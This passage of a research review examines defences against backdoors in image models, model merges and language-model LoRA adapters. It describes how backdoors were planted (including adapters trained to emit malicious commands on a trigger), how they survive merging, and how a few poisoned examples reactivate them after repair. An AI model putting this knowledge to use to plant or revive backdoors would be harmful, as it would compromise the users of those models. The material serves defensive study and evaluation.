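DiffSafeMerge scores each block of layers in each source model. It removes that block's contribution from the merged model and measures how the output changes, first on ordinary noisy images and then on the same images with an extra disturbance, such as a patch or a texture. A block is suspicious if three things hold:

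- Its effect is much larger on the disturbed images.
- The effect points in a similar direction when the merging weights change.
- Removing the block does little harm to ordinary noise removal.

The method then reduces the block's merging weight from w to

w(1 − ηa)

where a is the suspicion score, from 0 to 1, and η is the overall strength of the repair. The defender tries five strengths and keeps the largest that raises the loss on clean images by no more than 2%.

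The removed share goes to a trusted reference model from which all the sources descend, not to the other sources. Suppose two models each have a weight of 0.5, and one block of the first has a score of 0.8. At full strength, that block's weight falls to 0.1, the second model's stays at 0.5, and the reference model gets the other 0.4. If the defender instead rescaled the two models' weights to sum to one, the second model's weight would rise to about 0.83 (0.5 divided by 0.6), which would be dangerous if it also had a backdoor. In one test where Zhang and colleagues rescaled the weights this way, the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

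The defender needs the trusted reference and a few clean, unlabeled images. The experiments used eight images for CIFAR-10 and four for CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. The repair took about 16 minutes of GPU time on average, without retraining.

With Zhang and colleagues' method, attack success was zero in all 14 merges they tested, but with plain averaging it was already zero in ten of them and only 0.2% in another. The other three were serious tests, all against BadMerging, but they had used two of these to tune the method. Only the third, a CelebA-HQ merge, was a new case, and attack success there fell from 48% to zero.

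The two tuning cases were also unusual because the plain averages produced such poor ordinary images that a user would probably have rejected these models whether or not they had a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The plain averages had FIDs of about 430, compared with about 50 for a merge of two clean models. DiffSafeMerge brought the FID down to 50 and 60.

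DiffSafeMerge's effect on image quality varied in other tests. Merging two clean CIFAR-10 models raised the FID only from 50.4 to 51.2. On one CelebA-HQ merge, the FID rose from 248 to 340, even though plain averaging had already stopped the attack.

The protection may not come from the suspicion scores. In one tuning case, shrinking every block equally also reduced attack success to zero, with a slightly better FID than the full method (51.7 against 57.1). Using the reference model alone also worked, with an FID of 52.4. The method was also sensitive to its settings, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time with 16 clean images instead of eight.

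Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who optimised the backdoor against the exact suspicion score. The attack still failed every time. They don't report how well this backdoor survived plain averaging or uniform shrinking, so it is hard to say how much the scoring contributed.

### Merging for skills

The reference model did well in these tests because it could already produce the right kind of image. Zhang and colleagues point out that using it alone discards whatever the source models had learned. This loss matters a great deal when the aim is to combine skills, though little when removing a backdoor.

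Arora and colleagues could freely shrink the suspect model's share of the average because all their models did the same task. Someone who merges a coding model with a multilingual one wants both abilities, and each may be present in only one model. Developers therefore often add each model's changes at full strength instead of dividing by the number of models. When Chen and colleagues merged models this way, adding more models no longer diluted the backdoor. The attack succeeded 93% to 96% of the time with two to seven models, although plain averaging had stopped it at six. Scaling the changes down to 40% in a two-model merge still left attack success at 91.7%.

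The suspect model in these experiments was supposed to specialize in safety, and adding it to a merge of Llama models did raise the merged model's safety score on ordinary harmful requests from 73.8% to 83.3%. A defender who reduced its share of the merge enough to disable the backdoor would probably lose much of that improvement.

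## Backdoors that return after repair

In nearly all experiments so far, researchers measured attack success only right after the repair. But the owner may well fine-tune the repaired model again, and if a few of the new training examples contain the old trigger, the backdoor can quickly return. A low attack success rate can mean either that the repair removed what the network had learned about the trigger, or that it left most of this in place and only broke its link to the attacker's label.

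### A handful of triggered images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tried to tell these cases apart by retraining repaired networks for five epochs on a slightly poisoned dataset. For CIFAR-10, this dataset had 1,000 images, all clean except for a few with the trigger and the attacker's label: five for BadNet, one for Blended, two for the label-consistent attack and ten for SSBA.

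The tests covered five repairs. ANP prunes suspicious neurons, FT-SAM fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimization, and I-BAU trains the network to resist perturbations computed to fool it. FST fine-tunes the network while pushing its internal features to change. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network on images that contain the reconstruction.

Two other networks served as controls, one that had never had a backdoor and one that had gone through "exact purification". This means fine-tuning on images that contain the real trigger but have the correct labels. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it shows roughly what a thorough repair can achieve.

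The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet with 5% of its training data poisoned. Each cell gives the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after the retraining.

| Network | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 8.1 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 / 1.1 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 / 100 | 0.3 / 54.9 | 0.4 / 82.7 | 0.9 / 97.9 |
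| I-BAU | 1.6 / 100 | 5.8 / 100 | 1.6 / 94.0 | 2.5 / 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 / 100 | 2.0 / 78.9 | 4.8 / 72.2 | 3.1 / 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 / 100 | 0.8 / 99.9 | 0.6 / 85.5 | 0.4 / 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 2.5 / 68.6 | 2.6 / 100 |

All five repairs had brought attack success below 6%. After the retraining, attack success was above 90% in 14 of the 20 cases and never below 54%. Clean accuracy changed by less than 2 points, so the owner would have had no reason to suspect anything.

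This test needs a never-backdoored network for comparison, because enough triggered images can plant a backdoor in any network. Min and colleagues note that even ten BadNet images would have considerably raised the attack success rate on that network. Five images were enough to bring back a repaired backdoor, so the repaired networks did learn the backdoor more easily, but the difference was not enormous.

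The backdoors returned less consistently in other settings. On a 50-layer ResNet repaired with I-BAU, BadNet's attack success reached only 18% after retraining. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, the researchers retrained models repaired with FT-SAM, FST and BTI-DBF, using 10 to 35 triggered images. Attack success then ranged from 38% to 100%. They also found that an attacker can sometimes reactivate a repaired model's backdoor through queries alone.

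SAU, TSC's strongest rival, is vulnerable to the same retraining, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Attack success rose above 80% in most cases for SAU, ANP and BTI-DBF. A very low attack success rate right after repair therefore does not guarantee that the backdoor won't return.

Other evidence doesn't depend on retraining. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) identifies the neurons related to a backdoor and measures how similar their activity is in the backdoored and repaired networks. The similarity stayed high after various repairs, even though the trigger had mostly stopped working.

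### The straight line back to the suspect model

To find out why exact purification held up, Min and colleagues examined the networks on the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

As in path repair, t = 0 is the suspect model, but this line has no control point and is not trained. The researchers only measured how the networks along it responded to the trigger.

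With exact purification, the backdoor stayed inactive until t fell below 0.2, where the suspect model's weights make up more than 80% of the mixture. With the other repairs, attack success was already above 20% when t fell below 0.5. The researchers concluded that most repairs stop too early. They reach a network with low attack success that is still close to the backdoored ones, so a little retraining restores the backdoor.

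The error on clean images hardly changed along the line, so a defender can't use the clean set to tell how close the backdoor is.

Defenders who use path repair may make the same mistake. A network at a small t keeps its clean accuracy because it is close to the suspect endpoint, so a defender who chooses t by clean accuracy may prefer it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor sometimes stopped working as early as t = 0.1, but a network there is only a short distance along the curve from a network with a working backdoor.

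They found that moving further along the path reduced clean accuracy and barely lowered attack success. The extra distance might still have made the backdoor harder to reactivate, but they didn't test this.

However, a small t doesn't always mean a small change to the weights. If the two endpoints were trained separately, the network at t = 0.1 may be further from the suspect than a fine-tuned version would be. The worry is greater when the second endpoint is a fine-tuned copy.

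### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues propose a repair called Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), which tries to leave a margin between the repaired network and the backdoor. It trains on the clean set and on BTI-DBF's imitations of triggered images, with correct labels. The current network W starts at the suspect's weights W₀, and each update works as follows:

1. Find the direction from the current network back to the suspect, d = (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖.
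2. Build a temporary network a distance ρ back in that direction, W̃ = W + ρd.
3. Compute the gradient g of the temporary network's loss on a batch of images.
4. Apply that gradient to the current network, W ← W − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

(At the very first update, W equals W₀ and the direction is undefined, so the software has to treat that update as a special case.)

Ordinary training on these images slows down once the current network classifies them correctly, because the loss and its gradient become small. The temporary network is closer to the suspect and still misclassifies some of them, so its gradient is larger. The updates therefore keep moving W away from the suspect until the temporary network also classifies the images correctly.

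Suppose the backdoor works only within a distance of 1 from the suspect model. Ordinary training could stop just past 1. With ρ = 0.5, PAM would continue until just past 1.5, because only then would the temporary network have left the backdoored region. If later retraining moved both networks back toward the suspect model by 0.3, the backdoor would return in the ordinarily trained network but not in the PAM-trained one.

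A larger ρ gives a wider margin but lowers clean accuracy. The table shows this for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10.

| ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

In their main CIFAR-10 tests, the researchers set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for the other two attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way, but could pick a value that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold such as 92%, as the researchers also suggest.

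PAM resisted reactivation far better than the five existing repairs. The next table gives averages over the attacks for an 18-layer ResNet on each dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before repair | Clean accuracy after PAM | Attack success after PAM | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
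| Tiny-ImageNet | 73.1% | 68.2% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Clean accuracy fell by nearly 5 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The paper describes the loss as only around 2%, which is true of CIFAR-10. Retraining also raised attack success on Tiny-ImageNet to 7.5%, compared with an average of 1.4% for the network that was never backdoored. The SSBA attack had the highest success rate, at 14.3%.

PAM resembles FT-SAM, but computes its gradient at a point closer to the suspect model instead of one where the loss is especially high. To test whether the direction of this shift matters, Min and colleagues combined sharpness-aware training with BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers. After retraining, attack success was between 92% and 100%. This supports their explanation, although the combination was also a weaker repair before retraining, when the Blended attack still succeeded 42% of the time.

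PAM's main weakness is that it needs a good imitation of the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* points out that BTI-DBF is limited in its ability to produce one when the backdoor's features are entangled with those for the ordinary task. Path repair avoids this weakness because it doesn't reconstruct a trigger, but it therefore has no triggered images with which to check whether more repair is needed.

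### Suppressed but not erased in language-model adapters

*Suppression Is Not Erasure*, from November 2026, tests for the same problem in LoRA adapters for language models. An adapter changes each weight matrix it applies to by

ΔW = βBA

where β is a fixed scale. In this study, A compresses the input to eight numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. The study planted backdoors by training adapters on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 triggered ones, whose answers contained a malicious command. It covered models from three families, with between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and five types of trigger.

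The repair adds short suffixes to some instructions and measures how the adapter's output changes. For each weight matrix, it finds the main direction u of these changes and removes it from the adapter:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

This takes a few seconds and requires no training. On the smallest model, it cut attack success from 70.3% to zero over 1,000 test queries. The suffixes didn't need to include the trigger, because polite endings such as "thank you" gave nearly the same direction. The method failed on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor was spread across all eight channels of the adapter.

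To test whether the backdoor was really gone, the study merged the repaired adapter into the smallest model, then trained a new adapter on the merged model with five triggered examples. The table shows attack success on 12 prompts, in per cent.

| Starting point | Before training | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed from B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Base model without an adapter | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
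| Six directions removed from both A and B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The same, with six trusted directions added | 0 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0 | 0 | 42 | 100 |

The repaired adapter relearned the backdoor in one epoch, while the base model needed two. This is clear evidence that the repair left something behind, but the attacker gains only a small advantage here. By the third epoch, all of these models had the backdoor.

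Removing only one direction left 58% of the trigger's measured effect on the adapter's output. Removing more directions from both matrices lowered attack success after one epoch to 42% when 23% of the effect remained, and to zero when 12% remained.

Another problem arises if the owner keeps training the repaired adapter instead of merging it. The repair changes B but not A, so A still responds to the trigger. The gradient for B is the output error multiplied by A's response, and it has a component along the direction that the repair removed, so the first training step starts to restore that direction.

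The size of the remaining update did not explain the head start. Randomly rotating B in a poisoned adapter kept the update at its full size, but the backdoor then returned no faster than in the base model. This also suggests caution about Min and colleagues' result, because moving further from the suspect model's weights probably helps only if the move disrupts what the backdoor depends on.

The proposed remedy, Dual-Subspace Erasure (DSE), removes six of the eight directions from both A and B. This eliminated the head start on the smallest model but also removed about two-thirds of B by size. On InternLM2.5-1.8B, the backdoor still returned fully in the first epoch.

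A second version fills the six empty channels with directions from a trusted adapter. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, attack success after the second epoch was 43%, about the same as for an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples (42%). But most of the repaired adapter then comes from the trusted one, and a defender who already has a trusted adapter for the same task might do better to use it alone.

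*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports a more favourable result for its own repair, OrthoPurify, which also removes directions from the weights. Repaired models were retrained on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. The backdoor returned strongly after as few as 50 in models repaired with either of two pruning methods, but much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. The comparison doesn't include a model that was never backdoored, so it doesn't show whether the attacker had to start from scratch.

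### An untested question for path repairs

No one appears to have published a reactivation test of path connection or TSC. Min and colleagues did not include path connection among the repairs they tested. Peng and colleagues measured attack success only right after the repair, and their adaptive attackers modified the model only before it.

FT-SAM and FST also train only on clean data, and neither prevented the backdoor from returning. Path connection to a fine-tuned copy often leaves the backdoor working even before any attempt to reactivate it.

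Whether a backdoor would return after TSC is harder to predict. Mixing a network with a badly matched copy of itself might destroy the features that detect the trigger, not just their link to the attacker's label. But TSC's second curve starts at the suspect network, and the loss on triggered images rises only gradually along it. After the first round, at least, a smooth path leads back to the backdoored network, though two more rounds might move the repaired network far from it.

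The test would be easy to run, since it needs only five epochs on 1,000 images, and both papers used CIFAR-10 and many of the same attacks. It should cover several values of t. It should also include a never-backdoored network put through the same repair, because the repair itself might make a network easier or harder to poison.

### Who needs to worry

This kind of reactivation requires someone to train the repaired model on data that contains the attacker's trigger, so it doesn't affect a defender who never trains the model again after repair. It matters much more to a defender who repairs a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on web pages, user submissions or new data from the source of the original poisoned data. It also matters to anyone who publishes a repaired model for others to adapt, because they can't control what those users train it on.

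Even a thorough repair protects a model only against light contamination in later training data. If 1% of a data source is poisoned with BadNet images, a sample of 1,000 will contain ten on average, which is enough to start implanting the backdoor in a network that never had one. Defenders who train on such data need to filter it or repair the model afterwards, so it makes sense to fine-tune first and repair last. With TSC, each further round of untrusted training would require fitting six new curves and would probably reduce clean accuracy further.

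## What accuracy and attack success rates leave out

Clean accuracy measures how many answers a model gets right but not which ones, and an attack success rate covers only the trigger the researchers tested. A repaired model can therefore score well on both while failing on images it used to get right or still giving the attacker's label to other inputs.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Suppose that a suspect model classifies 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly. After the repair it still gets 900 right, but not the same 900:

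| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before repair | 850 | 50 |
| Wrong before repair | 50 | 50 |

A repaired model can have the same 90% accuracy as the original even though 5% of its answers have turned from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which studies model updates, calls the share that turned from right to wrong the negative flip rate. The change in accuracy is the difference between the two kinds of flip, so it can be zero even when there are many flips. The flips matter to an owner who relied on the old model for particular inputs, because one in 18 of its correct answers is now wrong, though they may not matter to someone who cares only about the total number of errors.

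Flips on this scale occur in practice. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of one language model on 1,000 maths problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 percentage points, but on 9.1% of the problems only the first version was right, and on 8.5% only the second was. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons. In a larger collection of published results, Singh found 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as its original, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) had already reported such flips in compressed models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*.

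Flips also make it harder to show that a repair has left accuracy unchanged. Let p be the share of test items that exactly one of the two models gets right, and m the largest difference in accuracy that the defender would accept. With the usual statistical settings (a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of success if the accuracies are truly equal), Singh's formula for the number of test items needed comes to about

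n = 6.18 p / m²

In the example above, p is 0.10. To show that accuracy has changed by less than 2 points, the defender would need about 1,550 images. That is more than half of a 2,500-image clean set, and the defender also needs those images to train the path.

A defender who samples from a path should expect some predictions to flip. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) point out in *Deep Ensembles* that networks along a low-loss path between two independently trained networks can have almost the same loss but make quite different predictions, especially in the middle of the path. A path between a model and its fine-tuned copy probably causes fewer flips, because the networks on it are closer together.

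A defender can measure the negative flip rate, unlike the attack success rate. This requires only the models before and after repair and some labelled clean images that the repair did not use.

### Losses concentrated in a few classes

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, ask a related question about classes. They distinguish a repaired model's total clean accuracy from how well it preserves the accuracy that the suspect model had on each class. For class c, they define the preservation loss as

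D_c = max(0, accuracy on c before repair − accuracy on c after repair)

A gain in one class counts as zero, so it can't cancel a loss in another. They report the largest loss in any class and the "tail loss", the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of the classes.

Suppose the 1,000 images in the example come from ten classes of 100, and the model originally got 90 right in each. If the flips are spread evenly, every class loses five correct answers and gains five, so every D_c is zero. If all 50 losses are in one class and the gains are in others, that class's accuracy falls from 90% to 40%. The worst-class loss is then 50 points and the tail loss is 25. Total accuracy is 90% in both cases. The class measure therefore detects damage concentrated in one class, but it can miss losses offset by gains in the same class, which the negative flip rate counts.

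Song and colleagues tested six repairs, including plain fine-tuning, ANP and I-BAU, against three kinds of backdoor on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. The clean set was 5% the size of the training set. For each repair, they compared versions of different strengths and chose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those with attack success of at most 10%. They looked at the individual classes only after making this choice. The table shows some of the results. D3 is a repair that pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point.

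| Data, attack and repair | Attack success after repair | Change in clean accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNet, fine-tuning | 3.0% | −0.6 points | 2.2 points | 2.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet, fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 | 7.1 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet, ANP | 5.7% | −1.9 | 12.4 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet, ANP | 2.3% | +2.2 | 4.3 | 16.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.7 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
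| GTSRB, Input-aware, I-BAU | 0.9% | +0.7 | 6.6 | 25.2 |

D3's repair of the Input-aware backdoor lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by 24 to 26 points in each of three runs. The repair still looks nearly perfect by the usual measures, because the attack almost never works afterward and overall clean accuracy is slightly higher.

Some of the smaller losses could be due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a fifth of the answers in every class switched at random between right and wrong, with either direction equally likely, the standard deviation of a class's change in accuracy would be about 4.5 points. Among 100 classes, the largest loss would typically be about 11 points. Losses of 25 or 52 points are too large to explain this way.

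It is hard to predict which classes will lose accuracy. The 52-point loss was in the attacker's target class, perhaps because removing the shortcut to that label also made the network less likely to predict the label when it was correct. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes.

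None of the six repairs samples from a path. D3 is the most relevant, because Min and colleagues found that moving further from the suspect weights made a backdoor less likely to return after retraining. On CIFAR-100, D3's worst-class loss was 25 to 30 points for all three attacks, so moving further may harm some classes in a way that total accuracy doesn't show. The harm also depends on the network, since D3's tail loss was 11 to 18 points on an 18-layer ResNet but 5 to 10 on a 19-layer VGG.

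A defender would struggle to measure these losses on CIFAR-100, where a clean set of 2,500 images has only about 25 per class.

### One trigger among many

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested whether other inputs could still produce the attacker's label after a repair had stopped the original trigger from working.

Researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers and compared each network's internal features on clean and triggered images. The average difference gave them a direction associated with the backdoor. For each test image, they then searched for a small pixel change that would move the features in this direction and produce the attacker's label. They call the results alternative triggers.

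On CIFAR-10, the search for alternative triggers was run on networks repaired with either neural attention distillation, which trains the suspect network to imitate a clean one, or BAN, which fine-tunes it while disturbing its neurons. After these repairs, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 21% of the time, where chance is about 10%, while the alternative triggers succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. Fine-tuning on images with the original trigger and correct labels gave a similar result for most of the backdoors.

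This does not show that the backdoors survived, because adversarial examples can make even an untampered network give a chosen label. Before any repair, an ordinary search for adversarial examples that did not use the backdoor direction succeeded on at least 97% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four backdoors. Abad, Franch and colleagues argue that alternative triggers differ from ordinary adversarial examples because they follow the backdoor direction. But they found that moving in this direction mainly raises the target class's score, which an ordinary adversarial example would also do.

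Running the same search on never-poisoned networks would help settle this. The researchers confirmed that the original triggers don't affect such networks, but they don't report how often the search finds alternative triggers that do. If the search succeeded 80% of the time on a repaired network and 75% on a never-poisoned one, the backdoor would explain little of the success. It would explain most of it if the rate on the never-poisoned network were 10%.

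This control would be essential for a model sampled from a path, because such a model would probably do badly in the search whether or not its backdoor was gone. Zhao and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of networks along a path gave little protection against adversarial examples.

Unlike repairs that train on a known or reconstructed trigger, path repair never uses a trigger in training, so the training can't suppress one pattern while leaving similar ones intact. Researchers can still tune the repair to a particular trigger, though, if they choose t by looking at attack success.

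A Post-it note on a stop sign won't always be in the same place or look the same size, so a backdoor that works on real signs must tolerate some variation. Researchers could therefore find some alternative triggers much more easily by moving, enlarging or fading the original, then measure attack success again. The success rate for one trigger is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve by choosing the most effective variation.

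### What most evaluations omit

Gorka Abad, first author of the study of alternative triggers, also led *SoK*, the 2025 review of 183 papers on backdoor defences. It found that most papers used three datasets and one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet. Only about a fifth used the full ImageNet. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, clean-label attacks were rare, and none of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021.

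About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, though many such tests are weak, including those in the path papers. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model. Most of the defences also had settings that their developers chose by experiment, and the developers did not explain how to choose them for an unknown attack.

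Abad and colleagues' experiments show why these omissions matter. They ran the defences with default settings and included networks that had never been poisoned. On CIFAR-100, I-BAU reduced these networks' average accuracy from about 80% to about 40%, and neural attention distillation reduced it to about 68%. On ImageNet, both repairs reduced accuracy to around 1% or less. Better settings might have prevented some of this damage.

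A defence's result at one poisoning rate may be a poor guide to its result at another. With Spectral Signatures, which removes suspicious training images, average attack success on CIFAR-100 rose from 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned to 95% when 20% was. With PDB, which plants a defensive backdoor during training, it fell from 34% to 21% over the same increase in poisoning.

Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success rates varied considerably for more than half of them, so a low rate in a single run is weak evidence that a defence works.

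The two main path papers did better than many in the review because both tested against an adaptive attacker and applied their method to untampered networks. But neither tested a transformer or the full ImageNet dataset, and both chose their recommended settings after seeing attack results. Peng and colleagues covered far more triggers and poisoning rates than Zhao and colleagues.

### Measurements for a sampled model

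A credible claim that a model sampled from a path is safe should include:

- Clean accuracy and attack success at regular intervals along the whole path, for several paths and several suspect models. This shows how wide the safe stretch is and how much it varies, for example when the attacker has prepared for the repair.
- Results at a position t that the researchers fixed before they knew the trigger. A rule for choosing t is also acceptable if it uses only clean data.
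- Several kinds of trigger, including clean-label attacks and variations of each trigger, at both low and high poisoning rates. The worst result matters as much as the average.
- The same repair on models that were never poisoned. This shows how much accuracy the procedure itself costs, and gives a baseline for alternative triggers and for attempts to bring the backdoor back by retraining.
- The negative flip rate on clean images that the repair did not use, and the loss in the worst-affected classes where there are enough images to measure it.
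- An adaptive attack that demonstrably does better than the ordinary one against at least some defences.
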